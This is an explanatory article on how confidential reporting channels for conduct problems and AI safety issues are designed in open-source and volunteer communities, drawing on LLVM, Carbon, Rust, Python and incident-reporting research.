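# Confidential reporting of AI safety violations in open communities: how the channels are designed and what they trade off

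## What a confidential reporting channel does in an open community

A confidential reporting channel is a private way to tell a small group of handlers about a problem, on the understanding that they will not reveal who told them. Airlines, railways and hospitals use such channels, and so do many open communities, meaning groups that work in public and let strangers join. These communities include open-source software projects, whose code anyone may read, copy and propose changes to, and volunteer groups that research or campaign on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). The person who makes a report is called the reporter, and the person or organisation it concerns is called the respondent.

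Handlers need enough detail to act. The reporter needs protection from retaliation, which is harm such as dismissal, exclusion or harassment done to someone for making a report. The rest of the community wants to know enough about the outcome to trust the people who decided it. Sharing a detail that helps meet one of these needs can easily hurt another, so most of the design of a channel is about balancing them.

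### Why open communities need private channels and find them hard to run

People in open projects normally raise problems in a public issue tracker, mailing list or chat room, and the archive stays online for years. This works well for ordinary bugs but badly for a complaint that a maintainer (someone who decides which changes go into the code) harasses newcomers. The maintainer sees the complaint when everyone else does, and it still appears in searches for their name even if it turns out to be wrong. Reporting a security hole in public also exposes it to attackers before users have a fix.

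People are even less likely to speak up when rank is involved. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, keeps its conduct committee separate from its steering committee because, according to its *Code of Conduct Committee Incident Reporting and Response Process*, power dynamics "often lead to systemic underreporting". In *Paradoxes of Openness and Trans Experiences in Open Source Software* (2024), five participants warned that a code of conduct without a commitment to enforcement may give contributors a false sense of safety. One contributor said "subtle microaggressions", rather than dramatic incidents, drive people out of open source. A public thread about a single slight looks petty, so a pattern may only become visible if someone collects complaints privately.

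A confidential reporting channel is hard to run in a volunteer project, which often lacks a company's personnel department, employment contracts and money for investigators. Its contributors may work for rival firms or for nobody. Pseudonyms hide a reporter's identity from strangers, but they also make it hard for the person handling reports to tell whether complaints from three accounts come from three people, and someone the project bans can return under a new name.

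The handlers also tend to know everybody involved. The *Code of Conduct Incident Response Plan* from CHAOSS, an open-source project that studies the health of open-source communities, lists a conflict of interest when the reporter or the reported person is the handler's own manager. By November 2020, RIPE, a forum for European network operators, had seen its group of trusted contacts shrink from three people to two. In *Python Community CoC & Procedures*, a post to a RIPE mailing list that month, Leo calculated that the group would need at least four members to adopt the Python community's two-thirds vote and allow for one member having a conflict of interest or being away.

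The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes and many other projects, has more people to draw on. CNCF lists three community members and two staff on its committee, plus three community alternates. Under the system CNCF (2023) introduced, alternates replace members who have a conflict of interest, and the committee can hand intake and investigation to outside professionals, partly to save its members time. Most volunteer groups probably could not afford to hire outside professionals.

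### What people report

Four different things reach these channels, and the right handler is not the same for each.

- A person's conduct, such as harassment or abuse of a leadership role. A conduct committee usually takes this, and the main thing to hide is who complained.
- A flaw in software or in an AI model: a condition or behaviour that allows a violation of a safety, security or similar policy, whether or not harm has occurred. Here the content is the dangerous part until someone ships a fix. The reporter may well want public credit.
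- The behaviour of an AI agent, an AI system that acts through tools, such as posting, sending email or running code. Handlers may not know who its operator is, that is, the person or organisation that runs it.
- An organisation's breach of its safety commitments, for example a company that releases a model without the tests it promised. The reporter is often an insider with a job to lose, and the community has no authority over the respondent.

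Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, distinguish issues from incidents, which gives another way to divide this list. An issue is a condition that could lead to harm, while an incident is an event that caused harm or a near miss that could have. Victims and bystanders can notice incidents, but an issue that has not yet hurt anyone comes to light only through deliberate checking, such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A channel for reporting flaws therefore has to suit testers, while a channel for reporting misbehaving agents has to suit victims and bystanders.

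### Open, confidential and anonymous reports

Reports also differ in who learns the reporter's name. In an open report, everyone who receives the information also learns who supplied it. In a confidential report, the recipient knows who made it but promises not to tell others. In an anonymous report, the recipient does not know who made it.

People who promise confidentiality may have to break that promise. *CHRONOS Science Program* (2026), which includes the conduct rules of a multi-institution research programme, sets out the limits openly. The programme handles reports "as confidentially as reasonably possible", subject to safety, fair review, fact-finding, the prevention of retaliation, legal obligations and external reporting. There are many exceptions, but reporters who read the list know how much confidentiality to expect.

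Anonymous reporters depend less on anyone's discretion, but their reports are harder to investigate. Straight Arrow News' *Millions of ‘anonymous’ crime tips exposed in massive Crime Stoppers hack* describes a 2020 tip from a woman who was enlisting in the US Army and reported a sexual assault by a recruiter. She asked for anonymity, and a military official replied that without identifying information it would be "nearly impossible for us to investigate". Wei and Heim, drawing on medical safety research, also warn that anonymous reports may be less reliable and that follow-up can be difficult or impossible. People still worry about exposure even in systems that do not take their names.

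### One report from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, an open-source project publishes an AI model. A contributor reads the test log of the latest release, sees that a maintainer has deleted a failed safety test, and emails the project's conduct committee, asking it to keep their name private.

The committee first acknowledges the email, because a reporter who hears nothing may give up or post the whole story in public. The Python Software Foundation, the organization behind the Python programming language, also requires an acknowledgment in its procedure.

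The next step is triage, the first sorting of reports by urgency, credibility and who should handle them. Kubernetes keeps a rota so that at least two people are watching for incoming reports, and the first readers judge severity and can call an urgent meeting. In the invented case, the first readers also have to decide who should handle the report, because a deleted test could mean misconduct by a maintainer, a flaw in a released model, or both. CNCF's written rules divide cases among project leaders, the conduct committee and foundation staff.

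The next step is recusal, in which a handler with a conflict of interest withdraws from the case. The Python Software Foundation checks for conflicts before its group meets and calls only the members who have none, but somebody has already read the report by then. If the committee's mailbox forwards to every member and one of them is a close friend of the respondent, recusal stops that member from voting, but they have already seen any names in the report. At the Python Software Foundation, a reporter who foresees this can avoid the shared mailbox by writing directly to one of the lead responders.

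During the investigation the committee gathers evidence and, as CNCF's *Code of Conduct FAQ* explains, may interview the parties and witnesses. Treating the respondent fairly now makes it harder to keep the reporter's identity secret. The maintainer needs to know which log a charge is about in order to answer it, but can then start to work out who had read that log.

The Python group decides a case by proposing and voting on a plan for changing the respondent's behaviour and a set of consequences. It then asks the moderators of the online community concerned to approve both, so more people know about the case at the end than at the start. Last, the committee chooses what to tell everyone else. Some committees publish a transparency report, a periodic summary of reports and outcomes with identifying details removed. CNCF's *Code of Conduct Transparency Report*, for example, gives the finding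 and the sanction in a 2025 case but not the name.

### How a reporter's identity gets out

The text of a report often reveals who sent it. One Californian who sent a tip about a drug-trafficking family begged the police not to mention any tip, because "they would know where it came from". Deleting names does not solve this. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual tests of text-cleaning tools count leaks of explicit identifiers but miss subtler cues that still allow re-identification.

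AI has made that kind of matching cheap. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, summarised their posts, removed the direct identifiers and gave the result to an AI agent with web search. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. These users had never tried to hide, and Lermen and colleagues say such profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. A report is also far shorter than years of forum comments. But someone looking for a reporter inside a small project has perhaps a dozen candidates instead of the whole web, and can compare the report with samples of each candidate's writing in the project's public archive.

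Metadata, the information that travels with a message, can also reveal who sent a report. The crime tips came from P3 Global Intel, a company that promised in its sales material that a tipster would "remain anonymous at all times". According to a confidential page for its clients, P3 could record a tipster's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. The feature was off by default, but clients could have it switched on. P3 then kept the data for up to 90 days and could release it on formal request in cases of serious misuse. Straight Arrow News points out that a police officer accused of misconduct in a tip might obtain the sender's IP address. In a volunteer project, a handler could expose a reporter without any such feature, by forwarding one email to the wrong friend.

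Stored reports can also be stolen. In March 2026 hackers passed more than 8.3 million P3 records, some dating back to 1987, to Straight Arrow News and a leak archive. The records included plain-text ID numbers and passwords that tipsters had been given to check on their reports. When *A Potential Breach of an Anonymous Tip App* (Langreo and Prothero, 2026) reported on the case on 20 March, P3's owner, Navigate360, had not confirmed that anyone had accessed sensitive data. US Senator Hassan's office later asked the company whether tips were "fully anonymous" or whether identifying information accompanied them. Many of the tips came from schools, and the school security consultant Kenneth Trump told Langreo and Prothero that children will not trust anonymous reporting if it turns out not to be anonymous. A project's shared mailbox holds far less, but old reports that nobody deleted make it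 vulnerable too.

Finally, a court can compel disclosure. In 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sent subpoenas (legal orders to hand over evidence) to critics during its lawsuit with Elon Musk. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) counted at least seven nonprofit recipients. One was The Midas Project, whose founder, Tyler Johnston, said in an interview quoted by Futurism that OpenAI wanted to know "every former employee we had spoken to and what we said to them". The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports a different explanation from OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who said the company was preserving evidence and looking for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. Whatever the motive, such a demand covers the records that a group would want to keep from an ex-employee's former employer,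 and a group has much less to surrender if it never recorded the names.

### Eight possible reporters and one published date

A reporter's identity can leak even if their name is never disclosed. The anonymity set of a report is the group of people who could have made it, given the facts disclosed, and ordinary facts shrink that group quickly.

In the example of the deleted safety test, eight people could see the log, so a random guess at the reporter has a one-in-eight chance of being right. The committee then publishes a notice that on 14 May it received a report of a maintainer deleting a failed test from the log of release 3.2. Every project member can read the server's access records, which show that only two of the eight opened the log on 13 or 14 May. The anonymity set is now two, so a random guess has a one-in-two chance of identifying the reporter, and a wrong guess directs the maintainer's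 anger at someone who did not make the report.

The committee could have written the notice differently. The figures below are as invented as the case.

| What the committee does | Anonymity set for the respondent | Anonymity set for other members | What the community loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the date and the release at once | 2 | 2 | Nothing |
| Delays: publishes in July and writes "between April and June" | 6 | 6 | Weeks in which people use release 3.2 without a warning |
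| Generalises: gives the date but writes only "altered test records" | 2 | 9 | Any way to tell which release to distrust |
| Groups: writes at the end of the year "three reports about test records, two upheld" | 8 | 20 | Timely warning, and any link between an act and its penalty |

Delay works here because six of the eight opened the log at some point in those three months, but the notice must also keep the date vague. A July notice that still gave 14 May would not widen the set of possible reporters. Generalisation widens the set for bystanders, since nine people opened a test log on those two days, but not for the maintainer, who knows which log it was. Grouping brings back all eight even for the maintainer, and for everyone else it widens the set to the 20 people with access to any test log. It needs other cases to group with, though, and a small project may have only one report a year.

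This analysis slightly overstates how well the committee protects the reporter. The table assumes that the maintainer learns nothing from the investigation, but the date of the committee's first contact is itself a clue. It also treats the eight candidates as equally likely, but if one of them quarrelled with the maintainer in April, the maintainer will suspect that person. The worst harm to the community, that users aren't warned, is easier to fix. Someone can rerun the test and publish the failure as an ordinary defect in release 3.2, which warns users while keeping the conduct case private.

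### Seven choices in designing a channel

A channel's designers decide who learns the reporter's name, among other things. Wei and Heim describe seven design choices for systems that collect reports of harm from general-purpose AI.

| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from incidents, or accountability for harm |
| Who submits and who receives reports | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments |
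| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
| How far the risk has materialised | Hazard, hazardous situation, near miss or harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary, or mandatory by law |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing with trusted parties, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action |

The study began with 22 industries in which failures can kill or injure and kept nine with well-documented reporting systems: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Its seven dimensions came from themes that recur in research on those industries. Of 30 articles on AI incident reporting, only three covered all seven dimensions, and 21 didn't address whether reporters would be anonymous.

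The framework fits open communities imperfectly. Its cases come from the United States, and in most of its systems a government agency receives the reports. Wei and Heim exclude whistleblowing because, they say, it often serves legal compliance and mostly collects information about things other than incidents. They also largely exclude security incidents. The framework also doesn't cover complaints about a person's conduct, though a conduct committee still has to settle most of the same questions. It applies most directly to reports about AI agents and safety flaws in models.

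### Learning and accountability

A reporting channel's goal shapes most of its other design choices. The goal can be learning, which means using past incidents to prevent future harm, or accountability, which means holding someone responsible through corrective action or penalties. These goals call for opposite designs, and Wei and Heim find that one system rarely serves both.

A reporting system meant for learning needs many reports, and most of the useful ones describe events that hurt nobody. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Laws generally require reporting only for serious cases, so the rest depends on people coming forward, often about their own mistakes. People report more readily when the recipient cannot punish them, which is why NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, collects American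 pilots' reports. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law shielded reports from discovery in court.

A system for accountability needs a recipient with power over the respondent, evidence that can withstand challenge, and usually a duty to report. Such systems can also work. Mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to US state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10% on average. But accountability and voluntary reporting interfere with each other when combined, because people stop reporting voluntarily if their reports go straight to an agency that can fine them.

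The reasoning is persuasive, but the claim that dual-purpose systems are rare is less well supported than a review of nine industries might suggest. The claim rests on two earlier works. Wei and Heim's classification of real systems could not have found many that serve both goals, because it treats the goals as mutually exclusive, though they acknowledge that the goals may not be so in practice.

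They propose a separate system for each goal. In the invented project, flaws would go to a security team with no power to discipline anyone, and complaints about people would go to the conduct committee. A maintainer who deleted a test by accident could then tell the security team without risking their position. But if the security team comes to suspect that the deletion was deliberate, it has to decide whether to pass the maintainer's name to the committee. If it does so even once, other maintainers will probably hear about it and may be less willing to report their own mistakes.

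## Code-of-conduct committees: the rules of LLVM, Carbon and similar projects

A conduct committee exists to hold people accountable. LLVM, a project that makes compilers (programs that translate source code into machine instructions), publishes one guide for people with a complaint and another for the volunteers who handle it, so an outsider can see how a case proceeds from the first email to the appeal.

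### How LLVM handles a complaint

A reporter normally emails a single address, which LLVM says reaches every committee member. LLVM listed seven members by name in September 2026, so anyone can check in advance who will read a complaint. At LLVM's developer meetings, people can also speak to an on-site team, which forwards the report within 24 hours. LLVM asks for contact details, the names of those involved and any witnesses, the time and place, an account of what happened with screenshots or links, and any worries about retaliation. It accepts incomplete reports and, for incidents at events, anonymous email.

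Under LLVM's *Response Guide*, the committee acknowledges a report within 24 hours and aims to agree on an outcome within two weeks. It checks whether the code of conduct covers the incident, looks through past cases for a pattern, and gives the respondent a week to present their side. There is no rule on how much of the evidence the respondent may see. The members should decide unanimously, and if they can't, the board of the LLVM Foundation, the nonprofit behind the project, helps settle the case. Sanctions range from a private warning to a permanent ban from every LLVM space, and include refusing to sell the person alcohol at events and not publishing the video of their talk.

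Before telling the respondent, the committee explains the proposed sanction to the reporter and anyone else affected. It asks whether they find the sanction acceptable and records their answer, but doesn't have to follow it. If the sanction is a ban, the people who run LLVM's servers and events also get the banned person's name and the restrictions, and must send all questions back to the committee.

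Someone the committee finds to have broken the code has 30 days to appeal. The same committee hears the appeal and will consider new or different evidence, so a respondent who argues only that it misjudged the original evidence is unlikely to succeed. A reporter whose complaint fails has no right to appeal.

Members must declare conflicts of interest before the committee meets, but a friend of the respondent may still take part if the other members agree. LLVM says a stricter rule would make it very hard to act on reports about well-known people, which seems fair in a project where the experienced contributors all know each other.

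A complaint about a committee member is harder to handle. LLVM's reporting guide bars that member from seeing "any reports at any time", while its response guide bars access only after the decision. Neither rule covers the shared mailbox, which that member also reads. Carbon is a programming-language project that Google started. Under its *Code of conduct*, anyone with a complaint about a conduct team member writes directly to the other members.

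### What Carbon does differently

Carbon based its code of conduct on LLVM's but changed who oversees the people who handle reports. At first, the project's three leads handled conduct issues. Carbon's *Introduce a new Conduct Team* gave this work to five other people, partly because the leads held the most power in the community and nobody could hold them to the same standards.

The conduct team still reports to the leads after every incident. The leads decide whether to make a public statement, and they hear appeals, but only against permanent measures such as bans and against requests for public action. A banned person can therefore appeal to people who did not make the original decision, which LLVM's appeal rules do not offer, but more people know about each complaint.

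Carbon also restricts what the parties may say in public. Someone who cites facts of the case to dispute a decision on the project's forums may commit a separate and "potentially, more serious" violation. Members may still criticise the conduct team and its responses in general terms, but they need explicit permission from everyone involved to mention specific facts. This protects reporters, but a respondent with a good defence can show it to the community only if the other parties agree.

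Confidentiality can also weaken as a team's membership changes. Carbon used to promise that new team members would not see reports made before they joined. It dropped the promise for future reports, partly because it would have kept the team from telling new members whom it had banned for reporting in bad faith. New members still cannot see reports made under the old promise, but people who join later may see reports made today. The same seems to be true at LLVM, whose guides do not restrict new members' access to earlier reports and tell handlers to consult past cases.

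### Confidentiality at CHAOSS, RIOT and the AI Alliance

The CHAOSS *Procedure for Making a Code of Conduct Report* warns that after a one-to-one incident the respondent may guess who complained, even if the committee removes the details. LLVM gives the same warning in nearly the same words. Both projects ask reporters to mention any fear of retaliation, and both say they can sometimes act on a pattern across several reports. This helps only if more than one person reports the same respondent.

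CHAOSS gives its handlers further options when a hesitant person reports face to face. They can take the report without recording a name, in which case the reporter gets no follow-up, or hold it and act only if the behaviour recurs or a past pattern comes to light. Handlers tell the respondent that they will never reveal the reporter, and they pass on any apology themselves. In the model script, someone has greeted a chat channel with "hey guys", and the handler describes the effect on women in the community in general so that the complaint doesn't point to one woman. No wording can hide the reporter this way when the complaint is about a private message that only one person received.

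CHAOSS also shows that a promise about who receives reports can become outdated. According to its reporting procedure, the mailbox reaches "all and only" three named people, but the response plan lists five committee members, and only two names appear on both lists. A reporter who wants to avoid a particular person cannot tell from these pages whether that person will read the email. CHAOSS does have a strict conflict-of-interest rule. Members with a conflict must say so but need not explain why, and they lose access to the discussion and the documents.

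The *Reporting Guidelines* of RIOT, an operating system for small networked devices, name the two people who receive mail sent to its reporting address. If RIOT makes a public statement, it keeps the identities of victims and reporters confidential unless they decide otherwise. It makes no such promise to respondents, and a public reprimand is one of the possible sanctions. RIOT offers no other address for a complaint about either recipient, though a reporter can see this problem before writing because both are named.

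The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, lists safety among its aims, but its code of conduct covers only how people treat each other. The examples of bad behaviour are harassment, insults, sexual attention and publishing private information, plus a catch-all for conduct inappropriate "in a professional setting". A steward could perhaps apply the catch-all to someone who knowingly released a dangerous model, but the penalties are warnings and bans, which don't affect the model itself. The code's one sentence on confidentiality obliges the stewards to respect the reporter's privacy and security. That sentence comes from the Contributor Covenant, a template that many projects copy. OpenSSF, a Linux Foundation group that works on open-source security, uses the same sentence and adds an email address and a promise to respond within three business days.

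| Project | Who reads a report | First reply | Whose identity stays secret in a public statement | Who hears an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLVM | Seven named members | 24 hours | No specific rule; only the foundation's board makes statements | The same committee |
| Carbon | The conduct team; the leads get a report afterwards | One business day | Everyone involved | The leads |
| CHAOSS | Three or five named members, depending on the page | 24 or 48 hours | Reporters and people harmed | No procedure |
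| RIOT | Two named people | 24 hours | Reporters and victims | No procedure |
| AI Alliance | Unnamed "community stewards" | No deadline | No rule | No procedure |

Conduct teams handle some AI cases because a person is usually behind the account. The 2026 summary in the *Transparency reports* of postmarketOS, a Linux-based system for phones, describes three. Two were complaints about AI contributions. The team emailed one contributor about the project's AI policy and, in the other case, posted a message on the proposed change. In the third case, a discussion about using AI in the project had escalated, and the team asked participants to be more respectful, particularly toward newcomers. None of the cases required the team to judge whether an AI model was safe.

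### What LLVM and Carbon publish

As of September 2026, the latest summary LLVM had listed covers the year to 15 July 2025, in which the committee resolved 12 reports, up from five the year before. LLVM describes each case in a few paragraphs. Five concerned one contributor, who got advice on tone, then a temporary ban, then a ban of at least 90 days with conditions. The contributor apparently opened a new account to get around the second ban. Another contributor lost access to LLVM's GitHub pages for a month after breaking rules the committee had set earlier. In three cases, the committee cleared the people who had been reported. The smallest case was an offensive username, which its owner changed the same day.

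One entry shows the limits of the committee's power. A forum moderator had twice removed a link from a job advert. The committee found this too confrontational and asked the moderator to restore the link, but the moderator replied that the committee had no authority over forum moderation. A video call did not settle the matter, and the case ended without sanctions.

LLVM aims to publish summaries at least twice a year. It did so in 2022 but has published them annually since. It posted the last two about three months after the periods they cover.

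Carbon publishes a community transparency report every quarter. CelineausBerlin's *Carbon Language community transparency report through 2025-12-31* gives the figures for the last quarter of 2025, and the same author's reports through 2025-03-31, 2025-06-30 and 2025-09-30 cover the first three.

| Quarter of 2025 | Messages that bots blocked for harmful language | Accounts banned |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 1 | 0 |
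| April to June | 1 | 1 |
| July to September | 3 | 2 |
| October to December | 5 | 7 |

Of the seven accounts banned in the last quarter, four had posted spam, two had deliberately used harmful language, and one kept posting job searches after a warning. These are small numbers for a chat server with about 4,800 members. The reports mostly cover routine moderation, much of it by bots, and do not give the number of confidential complaints the team received. They therefore show that someone moderates Carbon's spaces, but very little about whether the private channel works.

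### One LLVM entry, with the names removed

Report 10 in LLVM's 2025 summary shows how much detail remains after a committee removes the names. Someone opened a bug report on GitHub, which hosts LLVM's code and public issue tracker, and then complained to the committee that two contributors had created a hostile environment in the discussion. The committee cleared both contributors, found that the reporter had broken the code of conduct, and encouraged the reporter to apologise within a week. The committee rejected the reporter's appeal because it contained no new evidence, and the foundation's board upheld that decision after a formal complaint.

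LLVM left out the names, the dates, the bug report number and the words people had used. A reader can still learn that the reporter opened the issue, was frustrated that nobody had dealt with it, and argued there with two contributors. The tracker is public and searchable, and GitHub shows who opened each issue, so anyone who finds the thread can identify the reporter. People who took part in the thread can do so without searching. Cutting the sentence that says the reporter opened the issue would not have been enough, because the advice LLVM quotes further down mentions "your bug report".

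The entry may also discourage people from reporting. LLVM assures reporters that there is "no harm" in reporting something that turns out not to be a violation, and in this case the committee objected to the reporter's own comments in the thread, not to the complaint. But a nervous contributor could easily read the entry as a warning that complaining is risky.

Sanctions can identify people too. LLVM's 2024 summary described a contributor who had submitted a very large number of poor-quality changes, and listed the rules the committee had set for them, including a limit of one open change at a time. Anyone watching GitHub could look for a prolific contributor who suddenly slowed down. The 2025 summary then linked this person to the month-long block, so readers who had worked out the name from the earlier summary learned about the later punishment as well. LLVM did become more careful in one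 respect, as the 2025 summary leaves out the exact dates on which reports arrived, which the 2024 summary had included.

### Projects with one case a year

These summaries can expose people in a small project, although the standard argument for them is that they build trust without exposing anyone. rOpenSci, a community that reviews software packages for researchers, has published a summary every year, even when there was only one case to describe.

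rOpenSci (2023) reported that a package reviewer had been "extremely negative on a public channel", had shamed the package's authors on GitHub, and had later apologised. A reader willing to go through that year's reviews could probably find the reviewer. The reporter is a little harder to identify. But it was the reporter who told the committee about the apology, which suggests one of the authors, and a package usually has few of those. The reviewer's comments were public already. The summary added the fact that someone had complained about them, which is the part a reporter would want to keep private.

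The next two summaries also describe one case each, both about messages on Slack, the community's chat service. In the rOpenSci (2025) case, the community manager had replied visibly in the thread to an inappropriate message, so members could match the summary to the conversation. In the rOpenSci (2024) case, which involved a paywalled article, the participants had deleted the conversation. Deleting it probably protected them better than careful wording in the summary could, since later readers have no conversation to match the summary to.

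Larger communities have a similar problem when an entry mentions a small group. Carbon reported in early 2024 that it had banned a user for privately harassing "a team member". The server had thousands of members, but the moderation and conduct team had only 11 people a year later, so the victim may have been one of about a dozen.

*How Community Agreements Can Improve Workplace Culture in Physics* suggests a sensible rule. *How Community Agreements Can Improve Workplace Culture in Physics* (2022) recommends letting the size of the community and the time between reports determine how much detail to give. Some open-source projects already publish much less than LLVM:

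- The Fedora Project's *Fedora Code of Conduct Report 2025* gives only totals and describes no cases. Fedora, which makes a version of Linux, opened 14 reports in 2025 and issued one warning and no bans.
- Shuah (2026), in *Code of Conduct Committee report for October 2025*, gives one line to each of the three reports that the Linux kernel's committee received in six months.
- GNOME, which makes a desktop for Linux, also uses short entries. One of those in GNOME (2026) reads "Report about homophobia; removed privileges for the reported person."

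GNOME's format looks like the best compromise for a community with enough cases. Readers learn what someone did and what consequences they faced, but not where or when, and each entry is listed with 14 others. For a project with a single case, CHAOSS and GNOME's *Transparency Reports from the Code of Conduct Committee* both include a fallback. If the committee cannot describe a case without identifying someone, it notes only that a report was made. GNOME may also delay a summary when the timing would endanger someone's privacy, but this does little to hide who was involved in an argument in a public thread, because the posts are dated.

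### Do the summaries build trust?

LLVM publishes summaries because members otherwise cannot tell how, or even whether, anyone dealt with an incident. The interviews in *Paradoxes of Openness and Trans Experiences in Open Source Software* offer some support for this reasoning. Fifteen of the 21 trans contributors stressed the importance of enforcement, and participants described inspecting a project before deciding to join. A published summary is one of the few ways outsiders can see enforcement. The interviews are evidence of what contributors want, but they don't show that reading a summary makes anyone trust a committee more or report more often.

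Bare totals are a particularly weak basis for trust because a low number can mean opposite things. Fedora's reports fell from 23 in 2021 to 14 in 2025, and its committee credits a maturing culture of self-moderation. That may be right, but reports could also have fallen because people gave up on reporting. Django, which makes software for building websites, received four reports in 2025, fewer than in previous years, in part because a new group had started handling smaller cases. rOpenSci (2026) received none in 2025, which could mean that there was nothing to report or that nobody uses the channel.

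Low totals may miss many incidents. *Silent Is Not Actually Silent* (2025) examined 81 bug discussions that contained toxic comments and found that maintainers enforced the code of conduct in three. The true figure may be higher, since private warnings would not appear in a public thread. Even so, a newcomer reading those threads would have seen almost no sign that anyone enforced the rules.

Keeping names out of summaries also makes bans harder to enforce. LLVM does not publish the names of people it bans. In 2023 a banned person asked other contributors to submit code and post review comments on their behalf, and some helped without knowing about the ban. LLVM acknowledged that most members have no way of knowing who is banned and said it might revisit the policy. In the meantime it changed its rules so that anyone who passes on a banned person's work must take full ownership of it and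 handle all later discussion.

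## Disputes over undisclosed evidence: Rust in 2021 and Python in 2024

Members who can't see the evidence in a conduct case have to trust the people who can. That trust broke down publicly in two large programming-language projects. In 2021 Rust's moderators resigned, saying they could not enforce the code of conduct against the project's leaders. In 2024 Python's leaders suspended a well-known contributor and published a list of reasons, which many members found too vague or too weak.

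### Rust's moderators resign

All three of Rust's moderators resigned on 22 November 2021. In a letter quoted in Slashdot's *Rust's Moderation Team Resigns to Protest 'Unaccountable' Core Team*, they accused the core team, one of the groups that led the project, of "placing themselves unaccountable to anyone but themselves". They asked the community to agree on a way to oversee the core team and to let people outside that team choose the next moderators. They did not describe the case behind the dispute, "to maintain discretion and confidentiality", and they urged readers to treat any explanation from the core team with "extreme skepticism".

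Readers had no basis for judging the dispute, because the moderators had withheld the evidence and told people to distrust the others who had it. Three days later, the project's leaders published Rust Project's *In response to the moderation team resignation* (2021), in which they promised updates but gave no details either. Without those details, some commenters on Slashdot accused individuals, who could hardly reply without discussing a confidential case.

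*Follow-up on the moderation issue* (Levick and Bos, 2021) includes an email that Bos sent to about 300 project members on 10 December. Bos explained that the moderators and the core team had disagreed about a case in which the core team was an interested party. The two teams normally reviewed action against Rust team members together, so they had no procedure for such a case. They argued for eight months, until "no one could have full context". Bos withheld further details to protect the people involved, including those who had reported the issue.

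Bos was writing partly on behalf of the core team, so the email was the kind of statement the former moderators had warned about. But it admitted that the project had no clear process for a case involving its leaders, which is easier to believe than a defence would have been.

In May 2022 the two new moderators closed the case. *Concluding the events of last November* (Sybiern, 2022) described a long-standing communication problem "involving interpersonal conflict and burnout" rather than a simple breach of the code, and said everyone involved was in good standing. People who had inferred a serious offence from the mass resignation were probably wrong, although they still had only the new moderators' account to rely on. If the leaders had been able to publish a similarly general description in November, it might have prevented some of the rumours without identifying anyone, though the old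 moderators might not have agreed with it.

### How Rust now checks its moderators

Fixing the rules took longer. *Governance Update* (Levick and Bos, 2022) drew on more than 20 interviews with project leaders to list failures to avoid, including leaders holding themselves to different standards and people reinterpreting unclear rules while applying them. Meanwhile, a large interim group ran the project through a private chat. The group had no clear rules for making decisions, and the Rust Project's *On the RustConf keynote* (2023) blamed this for a second crisis. *Lessons from Rust*, a post on the forum of NixOS, another open-source project, argues that the group was too large and not focused on governance.

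On 20 June 2023, a Leadership Council replaced the core team and the interim group, as the Rust Project's *Introducing the Rust Leadership Council* (2023) announced. Each top-level team chooses one council member. Under the Rust Project's *Moderation, disagreements, and conflicts*, moderators can sanction anyone in the project, including council members, and the council cannot overrule them.

The main check on the moderators is a reserve group of at least three "contingent moderators". The council and the moderators must both approve these members, who may not belong to either body. They audit moderation decisions and take over if all the moderators leave.

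Anyone involved in a case can request an audit if the moderators plan a sanction that other people would notice, such as removing a project member from a role or excluding them from a project space for more than a week. The contingent moderators must then carry out the audit. Moderators have to mention this option when they warn or sanction a member. Council members can also start an audit if they think the moderators broke their own rules. Until June 2024, every sanction of this kind triggered an audit automatically, to make sure the process worked.

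The auditors review the evidence and messages and judge whether the moderators followed their written policies. They report to the moderators and the council, leaving out anything that could reveal private information "either directly or indirectly". The moderators may then change their decision, but nobody can make them. So the audit is little help to a respondent who accepts that the moderators followed procedure but says they got the facts wrong.

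Reporters also get some protection from the auditors. The list of contingent moderators is public, and no one on it can see private information that the moderators received before that person joined the list. A reporter can therefore check in advance who might later read the file. Carbon dropped a similar promise about new members of its conduct team.

If the council and the moderators cannot settle a serious dispute, either body can dissolve both by unanimous vote. Nobody removed this way may serve on either for at least a year. In 2021 the moderators could only remove themselves, but under this rule they could have forced the leaders out too. When NixOS's moderators resigned in a similar dispute in September 2025, someone replying to *A statement from members of the moderation team* cited Rust's rule as one that the NixOS leaders had failed to understand.

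Rust's system needs at least six trusted people (three moderators and three in reserve), which is more than many volunteer groups can find. The rules also don't require anyone to publish the number of audits or their results, so outsiders can't easily tell how well the system works.

### Python suspends a core developer

The Python Software Foundation's conduct work group investigates complaints and recommends a response. When the complaint is against a core developer, one of the people who maintain the language, the steering council makes the final decision. The core developers elect the council's five members.

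The 2024 dispute grew out of a heated debate about the Python Software Foundation's bylaws. One proposal let the board remove Fellows, members the foundation has honoured for their service, for breaking the code of conduct. It passed with 81% of the vote. According to the Python Software Foundation (2024), 45 of about 1,000 people left the voters' mailing list after the discussion became hostile, and some people who had not posted publicly complained privately.

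The steering council then suspended a core developer for three months. zahlman's *An open letter to the PSF CoC WG* says the suspension ran from 7 August to 1 November. zahlman is a critic whom the forum had banned, but the council's minutes in *Steering Council Updates for August 2024* (2024) also list the "Conclusion of the Code of Conduct violation" under 7 August.

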